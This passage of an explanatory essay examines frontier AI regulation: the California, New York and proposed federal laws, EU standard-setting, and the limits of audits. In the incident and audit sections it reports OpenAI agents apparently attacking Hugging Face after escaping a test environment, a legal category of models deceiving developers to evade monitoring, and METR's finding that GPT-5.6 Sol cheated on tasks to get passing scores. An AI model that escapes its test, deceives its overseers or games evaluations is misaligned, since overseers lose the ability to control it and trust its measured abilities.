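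The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would make federal testing a condition of release, has the slowest procedure for changing which models are covered. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, published by Biometric Update, reported that a new definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which normally requires a majority in both houses and the president's signature. The rule would stop an energy secretary from quietly raising the threshold to please a company, or lowering it to cover every start-up. But it depends on Congress acting before the threshold is out of date. On 2 December 2026, more than three years after the pause letter, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still referred to "the absence of comprehensive federal legislation".

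Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If the aim is to catch dangerous capabilities, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. In the example above, it would have to drop to 4 × 10²⁴ by 2026, and would then cover many developers far behind the leaders. If the aim is to watch the leaders, whose models are the most likely to show new dangers first, it should rise as they train larger models. California's legislators chose to watch the leaders, and told the technology department to recommend definitions that fit models at the frontier. They conceded in the law's findings that smaller companies or older kinds of model may one day pose a catastrophic risk, which could require another law.

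This choice makes sense if society uses the time between the first dangerous model and the cheap copies to prepare. Software companies can fix the security holes that the first model finds. Preparing for a new virus takes much longer, and three years may not be enough.

### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 this weakness became an argument against SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that California's legislature passed. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the bill as a stricter version of SB 53. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm.

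Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

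Wiener replied that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology without binding restrictions from any American policymaker. One reply to Newsom's objection about size is that his premise, that small models can also be dangerous, supports a broader law. Legislators should then add a rule for small models, as New York tried to do for distilled models, because exempting the large ones protects nobody. Newsom's other objection has more force against rules on products than against rules on catastrophic risk. A hospital's use of a model matters for patient safety, but a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous wherever its developer keeps it, and thieves could take it before it has any official use.

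Newsom's later decision also counts against the argument from size. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ line and, because of its revenue test, places its main duties on even fewer companies. But the duties had changed. SB 1047 would have made developers take precautions that the state could judge inadequate, whereas SB 53 mainly makes them publish the precautions they have chosen. Between the veto and the signing, a working group that Newsom had set up recommended transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests this may have encouraged Wiener to try again.

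### From a presidential order to state laws

Anderljung and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper that regulators cannot govern a technology they do not understand, and that companies hold most of the information. Reporting duties are meant to solve this problem. They called the remedy "regulatory visibility". Governments could invite companies to disclose information, compel them to report it, audit them, and protect whistleblowers. They also warned that the reports would attract spies and thieves, and advised regulators to collect only what they clearly needed and show it to few people.

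Biden's order came close to this plan three months later. Companies had to report training that was under way or planned, how they protected it, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, including whether the model helped with biological weapons or could copy itself. This way, the government would have known about a dangerous model while its developer was still building it. But Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence, rather than on a new statute. Trump could therefore revoke the duty without Congress, and did so in January 2025. Longterm Wiki contrasts this with the EU AI Act, which no executive can cancel by decree.

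In June 2026 Trump partly restored the government's visibility into frontier models. Under his order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. He specified that nothing in that part of the order authorised compulsory licensing. States have passed their own laws to fill the gap. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in its final form in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A similar Illinois law, which also requires independent audits, takes effect the same day.

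Whether the state duties last depends on Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and would have stopped states from setting new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let stricter state laws survive. Industry groups want a single national standard so that companies operating nationwide don't have to follow several sets of rules. In Keith's report, Fiefia objected to a federal proposal that would block state rules for three years, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Epoch AI's estimate implies that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 27 in that time.

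### What the regulator gets to see

Regulators can use registration to identify which companies to watch. In New York, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the registration deadline as 1 January 2027 and the penalty for certain filing failures as $1,000 a day. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. It does not list training runs, so officials learn less about what a company is building than they would have under Biden's order.

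California requires developers to report incidents within 15 days of discovery, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they first have good reason to believe an incident has occurred. In both states, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. This short deadline gets officials involved while they can still help, but early reports may be wrong, so both laws let developers amend them.

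The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Both laws list four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

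A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much these reporting rules leave out. It came very close to what legislators feared, but nobody was reported injured, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. Only the item on deception could apply, and lawyers could argue over whether escaping from a test environment deceives the developer and whether the agents showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the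 public cannot ask the state for OpenAI's report, if there was one, and will get only yearly summaries with the names removed.

The harms of an AI companion fall even further outside the definition. If a chatbot made ten thousand people lonelier, its developer would not have to report it, because the harm would happen to one person at a time and would not involve a weapon, a crime or the model escaping.

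Employees can fill some of these gaps. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for telling the authorities, or colleagues with power to act, about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way otherwise. The protection applies to dangers from any foundation model a frontier developer works on, including those below 10²⁶ operations.

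SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force. New York's act doesn't address whistleblowers, although Anderljung and colleagues had listed protecting them among the main ways to give regulators visibility into frontier AI development.

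A large developer in California or New York must publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages models used only by its own staff. California requires a description of how the company "approaches" these matters, while New York requires a detailed account of how it "handles" them. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days, but it can leave trade secrets and security details out of what it publishes. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, usually every three months. This may be the most useful duty, since it covers models before release.

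The transparency report that accompanies each new model must list the languages it supports and its intended uses, but not who uses it, for what, or with what results. A regulator could not tell from the documents these laws produce whether a model had done more good than harm, or for whom. SB 53's main provision on sharing benefits is a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give more researchers access to computing power. The plan goes ahead only if the state funds it.

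A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Each company writes its own framework and is not penalized for making it weak, so it has a legal incentive to promise little. A standard written by someone outside the company would remedy this.

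## Safety standards and who writes them

A safety standard is an agreed specification of what a developer must do or achieve. Its wording is the same for every company that adopts it, whereas the safety frameworks that California and New York require differ from company to company. Most standards are voluntary at first, and committees that include the regulated companies write many of them.

### Steps and results

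A process standard lists steps, such as assessing the risks before release, keeping records and naming someone responsible. An outcome standard sets a result, such as the largest share of tumours that a program for reading medical scans may miss. A company could meet a process standard by testing its program in several hospitals and recording the results, even if the program missed a third of the tumours. To meet an outcome standard, the company could use any method, but the program could miss no more than the permitted share.

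An outcome standard needs a measurement that tracks the harm. Hospitals can count missed tumours because most of them show up later, but nobody can count how often a model helps someone make a virus, since even one success would be unacceptable and testers cannot safely try it. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that tests for dangerous capabilities were at an early stage. They wanted tests that work the same way on every model, depend little on the evaluator's judgement and strongly indicate whether a model has the capability. Without such tests, standards for frontier models have to consist mostly of steps for developers to follow.

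### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Legislators can refer to a standard in a statute. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the state has since replaced, gave companies a legal defence if they had found and corrected a violation themselves and followed a recognised framework for managing risk. Public bodies can also buy only from suppliers that meet a standard, as Anderljung and colleagues recommended for high-stakes systems. A national health service could require this of every company that wanted to sell it software for reading scans. Members of the World Trade Organization have committed to use international standards in their own regulation as far as possible, so an international committee can influence the law of countries that sent nobody to its meetings.

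Since 1985, the European Union has limited many of its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to private standards bodies. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks a recognised European body to write a standard for a particular law, and the body's committees draft it. The Commission then checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. From then on, regulators presume that a company following this "harmonised standard" complies with the parts of the law the standard covers, which lawyers call the presumption of conformity.

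A company may ignore the standard and show in some other way that it meets the law. But it must then prove this with its own evidence, which few small companies could afford, while competitors that follow the standard are presumed to comply. In practice, following the voluntary standard becomes the usual way to obey the law.

### The standards proposed in 2023

Anderljung and colleagues proposed four initial standards for frontier developers. Developers would first assess a model's risks during and immediately after training, looking for dangerous capabilities and testing how reliably the model does what its users and developer intend. They would count a capability as dangerous only if the model made harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. By this test, a chatbot that only repeats information found in library books adds little risk.

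Outside experts would then examine the model and the assessment, with enough access, time and money to avoid giving false assurance. The results would determine whether and how the developer could release the model. After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model, because new techniques can strengthen it and users find new abilities in it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested repeating a lighter assessment about every three months and before any large update. The developer would also need to be able to withdraw the model quickly, which it cannot do once it has published the weights.

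These steps drew wide support among specialists. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 98% agreed that leading laboratories should assess risks before release. It is harder to agree on which results should stop a release, and Anderljung and colleagues offered an example four-level scheme for deciding this.

| Assessed risk to public safety | Conditions for release | Example |
|---|---|---|
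| No severe risk | No extra restrictions | A chatbot that answers simple biology questions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on giving the weights to high-risk parties | An assistant that reads and combines scientific literature as well as a person but cannot produce new insights |
| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | Safeguards such as identity checks on users, bans on certain applications, restriction to beneficial applications and strict monitoring | An assistant that can help create vaccines but could also predict pathogens that evade them |
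| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | No release; the developer protects the model from theft and considers deleting it | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself |

Benefit enters the scheme only at the level of the vaccine assistant, where one possible safeguard is "restricting deployment to beneficial applications". Anderljung and colleagues did not explain who would decide which applications are beneficial, or by what measure. In a footnote, they wrote that a decision to deploy should also consider the good that responsible deployment could do. Elsewhere they noted that trade-offs between risk and reward often depend on context and that hard ones call for a legitimate way of deciding, but they did not say who should decide.

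The levels rank only danger, so they also treat very different models alike. An assistant that could write advertisements and predict dangerous pathogens would have some severe risks and some safe uses, just like the vaccine assistant. Most people would probably accept more risk for vaccines than for advertisements, but a regulator using the scheme could not record that difference.

### Sorting the uses of a vaccine assistant

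The vaccine assistant's two abilities overlap. Someone designing a vaccine against a fast-changing virus wants to know which mutations would defeat it, so the vaccine can cover them. An attacker could use the same answer as a list of what to build. A filter that blocked every question about immune escape would remove much of the benefit along with the danger.

Identity checks would keep out some attackers, but they would not tell the developer which applications are beneficial. Imagine that four honest customers apply:

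- a university developing a vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poor countries;
- a drug company improving a vaccine that only rich countries can afford;
- a farm supplier protecting chickens from flu;
- a defence ministry predicting which pathogens an enemy might use, and keeping the results secret.

The university's project would reach the most people who now have no protection. The drug company's would help fewer of them, although its revenue might pay for other research. The farm supplier's seems minor now but would matter much more if a strain of bird flu started to infect people. The ministry's might protect its citizens, but it would also create a catalogue of dangerous pathogens that someone could steal. If the developer judged which projects were beneficial, it would have a commercial reason to favor its paying customers. A regulator would have less reason to favor them, but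 would need to understand vaccine research as well as they do.

Banning certain applications is easier than restricting the assistant to beneficial ones, because it only requires recognising a few clear dangers and permits everything else. Under the stricter rule, every application is prohibited until someone approves it. That is safer where one mistake could start an epidemic, but applying the safety standard then means judging the merits of research, which its drafters had not prepared for.

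The benefits could also change the risk level. Anderljung and colleagues advised assessors to consider society's defences, since a capability is less dangerous if people can protect themselves against it. If the assistant helped laboratories make vaccines within weeks, the pathogens it could predict would threaten fewer people, and assessors might move it to a lower level. But in a country that could not buy the vaccines, the danger would stay as high as before. An accurate safety rating would therefore depend partly on who receives the benefits, and the scheme has no step for finding out who does.

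### NIST, ISO and the European code

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published the most influential American framework, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023, shortly before the pause letter. It added a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The framework is voluntary and has four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation assigns responsibility for risks, works out the context in which people will use the system, measures the risks and then deals with them. The mapping step includes examining and documenting the system's expected benefits. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. A company could record that its scan reader helps rich hospitals, tolerate its failures in poor ones, and still follow the framework.

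In December 2023 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews, and a company can hire a certification body to confirm that it meets the requirements. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so it does not show that any particular model is safe.

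The European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for quality management under the AI Act and ruled it unsuitable, finding that the two texts differ fundamentally in their purpose and in what they mean by risk. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which for a company can include a missed business opportunity. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company might manage its own uncertainty very well while its product harms other people.

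For general-purpose models, the EU used a code of practice instead of a standard. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, scholars and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its safety chapter is for those whose models pose a systemic risk. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also define levels of risk in advance and explain which they would accept. This resembles the four-level scheme of 2023, except that each developer defines its own levels. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

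Signing does not bring the presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised standards can do that, and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

### The late European standards

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies that bring together Europe's national standards organisations, to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a new one in August 2025. According to the Substack newsletter adamleonsmith, the causes included the complexity of the task, requirements that no international standard covered, and the need for agreement within one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory.

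In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure. Drafts normally go out for comment, in a stage called the enquiry, and later to a formal vote. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allowed the committee to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well, and to leave the comments for the next version. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. CMS, a law firm, reported that several committee members had warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

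The first standard, EN 18286, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, more than three years after the request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. It is therefore a process standard. Providers of high-risk AI who follow it will be presumed to meet the Act's article on quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The other standards were still in development.

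By then lawmakers had postponed the duties themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites the delayed standards as one reason complying had proved a heavier burden than lawmakers expected. Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, now start in December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, which would probably include the scan reader, start in August 2028.

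This method was meant to speed up lawmaking, but the date moved because a private committee was late. No politician had argued that patients needed less protection in 2026 than in 2028. Each delay benefits companies that help write a standard but would rather not have the duty. The causes that the newsletter lists are enough to explain the delay without deliberate stalling, but the method gives companies no reason to hurry.

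### What binds whom at the end of 2026

Few of these documents bind anyone directly. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 have force only where a contract or law refers to them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but not to adopt any particular one. EN 18286 is optional, and the duty it helps companies meet has not yet taken effect.

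The strongest obligations fall on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, whether or not they signed the code. The AI Act's duties for these companies have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while Meta, which did not sign, has to convince the Commission by other means.

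The code thus has legal weight, although it is not law. If a signatory sets a very lenient level of acceptable risk, the Commission can object that it falls short of the Act, so European developers have less freedom to set their own standards than Californian ones. However, the Commission would have to decide what level is acceptable, and neither the Act nor the code gives a numerical threshold.

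### Who decides what is acceptable

Critics of standards bodies object that such decisions are political. They say that committees settle questions of value as though they were technical, that companies dominate the committees, and that the public has no members on them. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, made a similar complaint about the AI standards to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry, noting that the Commission had asked two private organisations for standards that would help minimise risks to safety and fundamental rights.

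The scan reader shows how a question of value can look technical. Out of every 1,000 patients with a tumour, 900 belong to a group the training data represents well and 100 to a group it represents badly. Version A of the program misses 5% of the tumours in each group, or 50 in all. Version B misses 3% in the larger group and 9% in the smaller one, or 36 in all (27 + 9). Version B finds 14 more tumours overall but misses four more in the smaller group.

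Only version B would meet a standard that allowed at most 4% of tumours to be missed overall, and only version A would meet one that allowed at most 5% to be missed in any group. Engineers can measure every rate in the example, but the measurements do not determine which limit to choose, so whoever writes the limit decides which patients benefit. The AI Act requires providers to reduce risks to an acceptable level but does not specify to whom the remaining risk must be acceptable.

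Defenders of the European method reply that elected lawmakers have already settled the values in the essential requirements, and that public authorities check the rest. The European Commission had seven officials registered as observers with the AI committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard or write its own specifications, and the European Parliament and member states can object after it cites one. These powers could stop a standard that ignored the law, but they would do little about the scan reader, because either limit is a fair reading of "acceptable". The Commission's observers have no vote, and the Commission considers itself "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance" once the legal requirements are met.

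In response to the complaint that companies dominate the committee, the Commission said that the work needs industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the Commission has no official figures and its list of members does not show who employs them. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with technology companies as clients, which is why the complainants wanted consultants to name their clients. Experts whose employers pay for their time can also attend more meetings than volunteers.

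Anderljung and colleagues also worried about regulatory capture. They wanted AI ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives to help write standards, and listed safeguards for regulators such as a waiting period before former officials can work for the companies they regulated. A waiting period does little on a standards committee, where members draft the rules while still employed by a company. Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an AI company or its research arm among their affiliations, so people from the industry also helped write the proposal to regulate it.

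The public is partly represented, since groups for consumers, trade unions, small businesses and environmental interests all follow the committee's work. The consumer group, ANEC, has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on widening participation, which reviews ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The small-business group chairs the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards.

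But these groups share about €4.2 million a year in EU grants, which has to cover their standards work on every subject, including AI, and the environmental group barely takes part in the technical discussions. They represent organised interests, and no one on the committee represents the patients in the scan reader's smaller group unless one of the organisations takes up their case. An ordinary citizen can still comment during the enquiry, but under the faster procedure the committee could leave its answer to the next version, after companies had begun to rely on the first.

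Outsiders also find it hard to learn who argued for what. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or employer without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. According to the AI Standards Hub, people needed access to the meetings or fragments of minutes to get a clear picture before the first drafts went out for comment. The Commission argues that the public's right to read the law does not cover drafts, because they are not yet part of EU law, and that releasing the papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The distinction between drafts and law may hold up in court, but it means citizens have a right to read the text only after the committee has chosen the limits.

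Process standards set no limits, so each company chooses how many missed tumours to accept, as it does under the NIST framework. Keeping to them might avoid the objection, but the public would have even less say than it would through a committee. It would be better for elected lawmakers to choose between an overall limit and a limit for each group, and for the committee to work out how to measure the misses. The EU could do this without abandoning its method, though lawmakers would need to know which choices are hidden in the drafts.

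On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot compel the Commission to act, but if it agreed, outsiders could at least see whose experts had chosen a limit in time to argue for a different one.

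## Audits and what an auditor can judge

Standards protect people only if someone checks whether developers follow them. In an audit, someone other than the people who did the work checks a developer, a model or a product against a stated criterion. The 2023 letter asked for independent auditors, but the frontier laws of California and New York don't require developers to hire one.

### The parts of an audit

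Anyone who commissions an audit has to settle five things:

- the auditor, who does the checking;
- the object, which may be a company, a model or a product;
- the criterion, meaning the rule or limit the object has to meet;
- the evidence, such as documents, interviews or test results;
- the consequence if the object fails.

Suppose a health service is considering buying the scan reader and sets a limit: the program may miss no more than 5% of tumours in any group of patients. It hires a university team to test the program on old scans from twenty hospitals, where doctors already know which patients had cancer. If the program exceeds the limit in any group, the health service won't buy it. Without the limit, the team could report that the program misses 9% of tumours in one group, but not whether that is acceptable. The company could ignore the report if it didn't risk losing the sale.

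People often use "audit" loosely for three other activities: evaluation, red teaming, and certification. An evaluation produces a measurement without judging it. Red teaming is a search for weaknesses. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack proves little, because a better attacker might have succeeded. A company can evaluate or red-team its own model, and an auditor can use the results as evidence. Certification is a formal statement that something has met a criterion. Customers and regulators use it in place of seeing the evidence themselves, so it is only as reliable as the audit behind it.

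### Company, model and product

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed auditing at three layers. A governance audit examines who is responsible for safety at the company, how the company manages risk and what records it keeps. It could reveal that a laboratory's safety team has no power to delay a release. A model audit examines the model before release, including how reliable and secure it is. It could reveal the vaccine assistant's ability to predict pathogens that evade vaccines. An application audit examines a product built on the model. It could reveal that a scan reader works well in the hospitals where its makers tested it but badly in clinics with older scanners.

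Passing one of these audits is little evidence of passing the others, since a sound model can still power an AI companion that leaves its users lonelier. Mökander and colleagues therefore wanted auditors to share their findings across layers. If model auditors found a model unreliable on medical questions, for example, the auditor of a medical product built on it would know where to look first.

Most legislation on auditing frontier AI covers the developer and its model. Those audits are manageable because few companies train frontier models. Thousands of companies build products on these models, so auditing the products would require far more auditors. But people gain or lose mainly through products, so an auditor who doesn't examine how they are used, for example in a clinic or by a lonely man in the evenings, has no evidence about benefit by any criterion.

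### What an auditor needs

Outside audits had strong support among specialists by 2023. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which Anderljung and colleagues cited on risk assessment, reports a survey of experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 responded, and 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that leading laboratories should commission third-party audits of their models before deploying them. Laboratory staff, whose employers would have to submit to the audits, agreed with the proposed practices more, on average, than the others did. The survey did not cover the wider public, and agreement that audits should happen leaves open who chooses the auditor and what the auditor checks.

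An auditor first needs access. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so an auditor who could only use OpenAI's public products could not have seen the problem. Auditors may need internal logs, interviews with staff, and versions of a model without its safeguards. Companies have reason to be wary, since every outsider with access could leak the weights or trade secrets.

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of those who do have worked for a company that makes one. An auditor who gets only a week with a model before launch will miss many of the abilities that users find later.

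Auditors struggle to stay independent when the companies they audit pay them. An auditor who fails a company may lose the next contract to a more lenient rival. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and neither firm survived the scandal that followed. A regulator could choose the auditor instead, or collect fees from all developers and pay auditors from the pool.

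Publishing an audit's results lets people outside the company act on them. If only the company sees the report, hospitals can't use it to decide whether to buy the model, and journalists can't ask why the company hasn't fixed the problems. But a full report on how to bypass a model's safeguards would also help attackers, so a sensible compromise is to publish the conclusions and give the regulator the full report.

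### One test, three results

Even a capable and honest assessor has to make choices that can change the result. METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI models can do by themselves, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended.

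Suppose a model tries a task ten times, solving it honestly four times, cheating three times and failing three times. Its success rate is 40% if the assessor counts cheating as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if the assessor leaves out the attempts with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a 50% threshold, the task is too hard for the model by the first count and within its reach by the other two. Repeated over many tasks, this choice can greatly change the measured time horizon.

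How an assessor should score cheating on a test depends on what the assessor wants to know. A company that wants to hand work to the model should count cheating as failure, because it needs the work done. A regulator worried about models escaping human control might not want to, because that would lower the model's danger score, and a model that finds its way around a test may be more worrying than one that simply fails.

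If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the limit by the lowest count and at nearly seven times the limit by the highest. A developer could avoid the safeguards, without anyone lying, by hiring an auditor who prefers the lowest count. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and it reported all three, which let readers see how much the result depended on the scoring. An auditor who had to answer yes or no would have had to pick one. Audit criteria therefore have to include the scoring rules, and someone has to set those rules before the developer knows which ones favour its model.

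### Why an auditor cannot certify benefit

Accountants can certify a company's accounts because their profession has agreed, over a long time and after many scandals, on how to count revenue and debts. There is no agreed way to measure the good that a general-purpose model does. Auditors can report only against a criterion, so they can certify that a developer ran its safety tests, kept its records and put someone in charge, but not that its model does more good than harm.

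An auditor asked to certify the AI companion as beneficial would have to invent the criterion. It could measure the hours people spend with the companion, how satisfied they say they are, or how many friends they still see after a year. A product could easily do well on the first two and badly on the third. By choosing a measure, the auditor would be deciding what makes a friendship or a life good, which it was not hired to do. The company could also shop around for an auditor whose measure favored its product.

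Safety criteria are also vague, as the GPT-5.6 Sol result shows, so the difference between auditing safety and auditing benefit is partly one of degree. But even without good measurements, a safety auditor can check whether a company followed its procedures, whereas hardly anyone has written procedures for benefit that an auditor could check.

Auditors could still check narrower claims, such as whether a company honestly reported a trial of the scan reader. If a company had promised to supply 500 clinics in poor regions at cost, an auditor could count the clinics and inspect the invoices. The White House commitments of 2023 contained no such number to check. Checking promises like this is the most useful thing audits could do for benefit-sharing, but someone else has to make the promises precise first.

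A safety audit could also mislead customers. Many would take "independently audited" to mean that a product is good for them, when the auditor may only have confirmed that the company followed its own safety plan.

### The FRONTIER Act

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It is the most detailed American proposal for auditing frontier AI. It would create two different checks, with greater duties for larger developers.

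Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year. A developer counts as large if, over the past three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The revenue threshold is much lower than California's, so fewer well-funded laboratories would be exempt. The auditor would check whether the developer has substantially complied with its own published safety framework. The developer writes that framework, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for it, so a company could not pass the audit by promising almost nothing.

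Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. It would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough as well as whether the developer keeps its promises, and it would cover both released models and those used only internally.

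The sponsors addressed several of the conditions for a useful audit, but the developer would still choose and pay both auditors. Both kinds of auditor would see unredacted records and could talk to staff, although a developer could forbid the annual auditor to take notes or remove documents. The developer and its annual auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. Verifiers would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy.

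### Benefit as a legal criterion

The verifier would have to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is, but it does not define benefit.

The natural way to apply the definition is to multiply each benefit *b* by its probability *p*, multiply each catastrophe *c* by its probability *q*, and compare the totals:

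Σ *pᵢbᵢ* > Σ *qⱼcⱼ*

Suppose a verifier thinks the vaccine assistant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an epidemic that kills a million people. That is 100 expected deaths a year. The vaccines it helps create would save 150 lives a year if they reached everyone who needed them, but 60 if they reached only countries that can pay. The assistant therefore passes on the first assumption and fails on the second, even though its safeguards are the same.

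Under either assumption, the developer could pass by halving the risk, which is presumably what the sponsors want, or by persuading the verifier that the benefits will be larger. Forecasts of cures are easy to make and hard to refute. If a verifier accepted Amodei's prediction that AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, the expected benefits would outweigh a great deal of risk. A verifier could also measure benefits in lives, money, convenience or all three, and if revenue counted, a model that writes advertisements might be judged very beneficial.

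The comparison also leaves out some harms because the bill, like the state laws, counts only large single incidents as catastrophic. It might count the pleasure that millions of people take in an AI companion as a benefit but would not count the loneliness the companion causes as a harm, so a model could pass this test and still do more harm than good.

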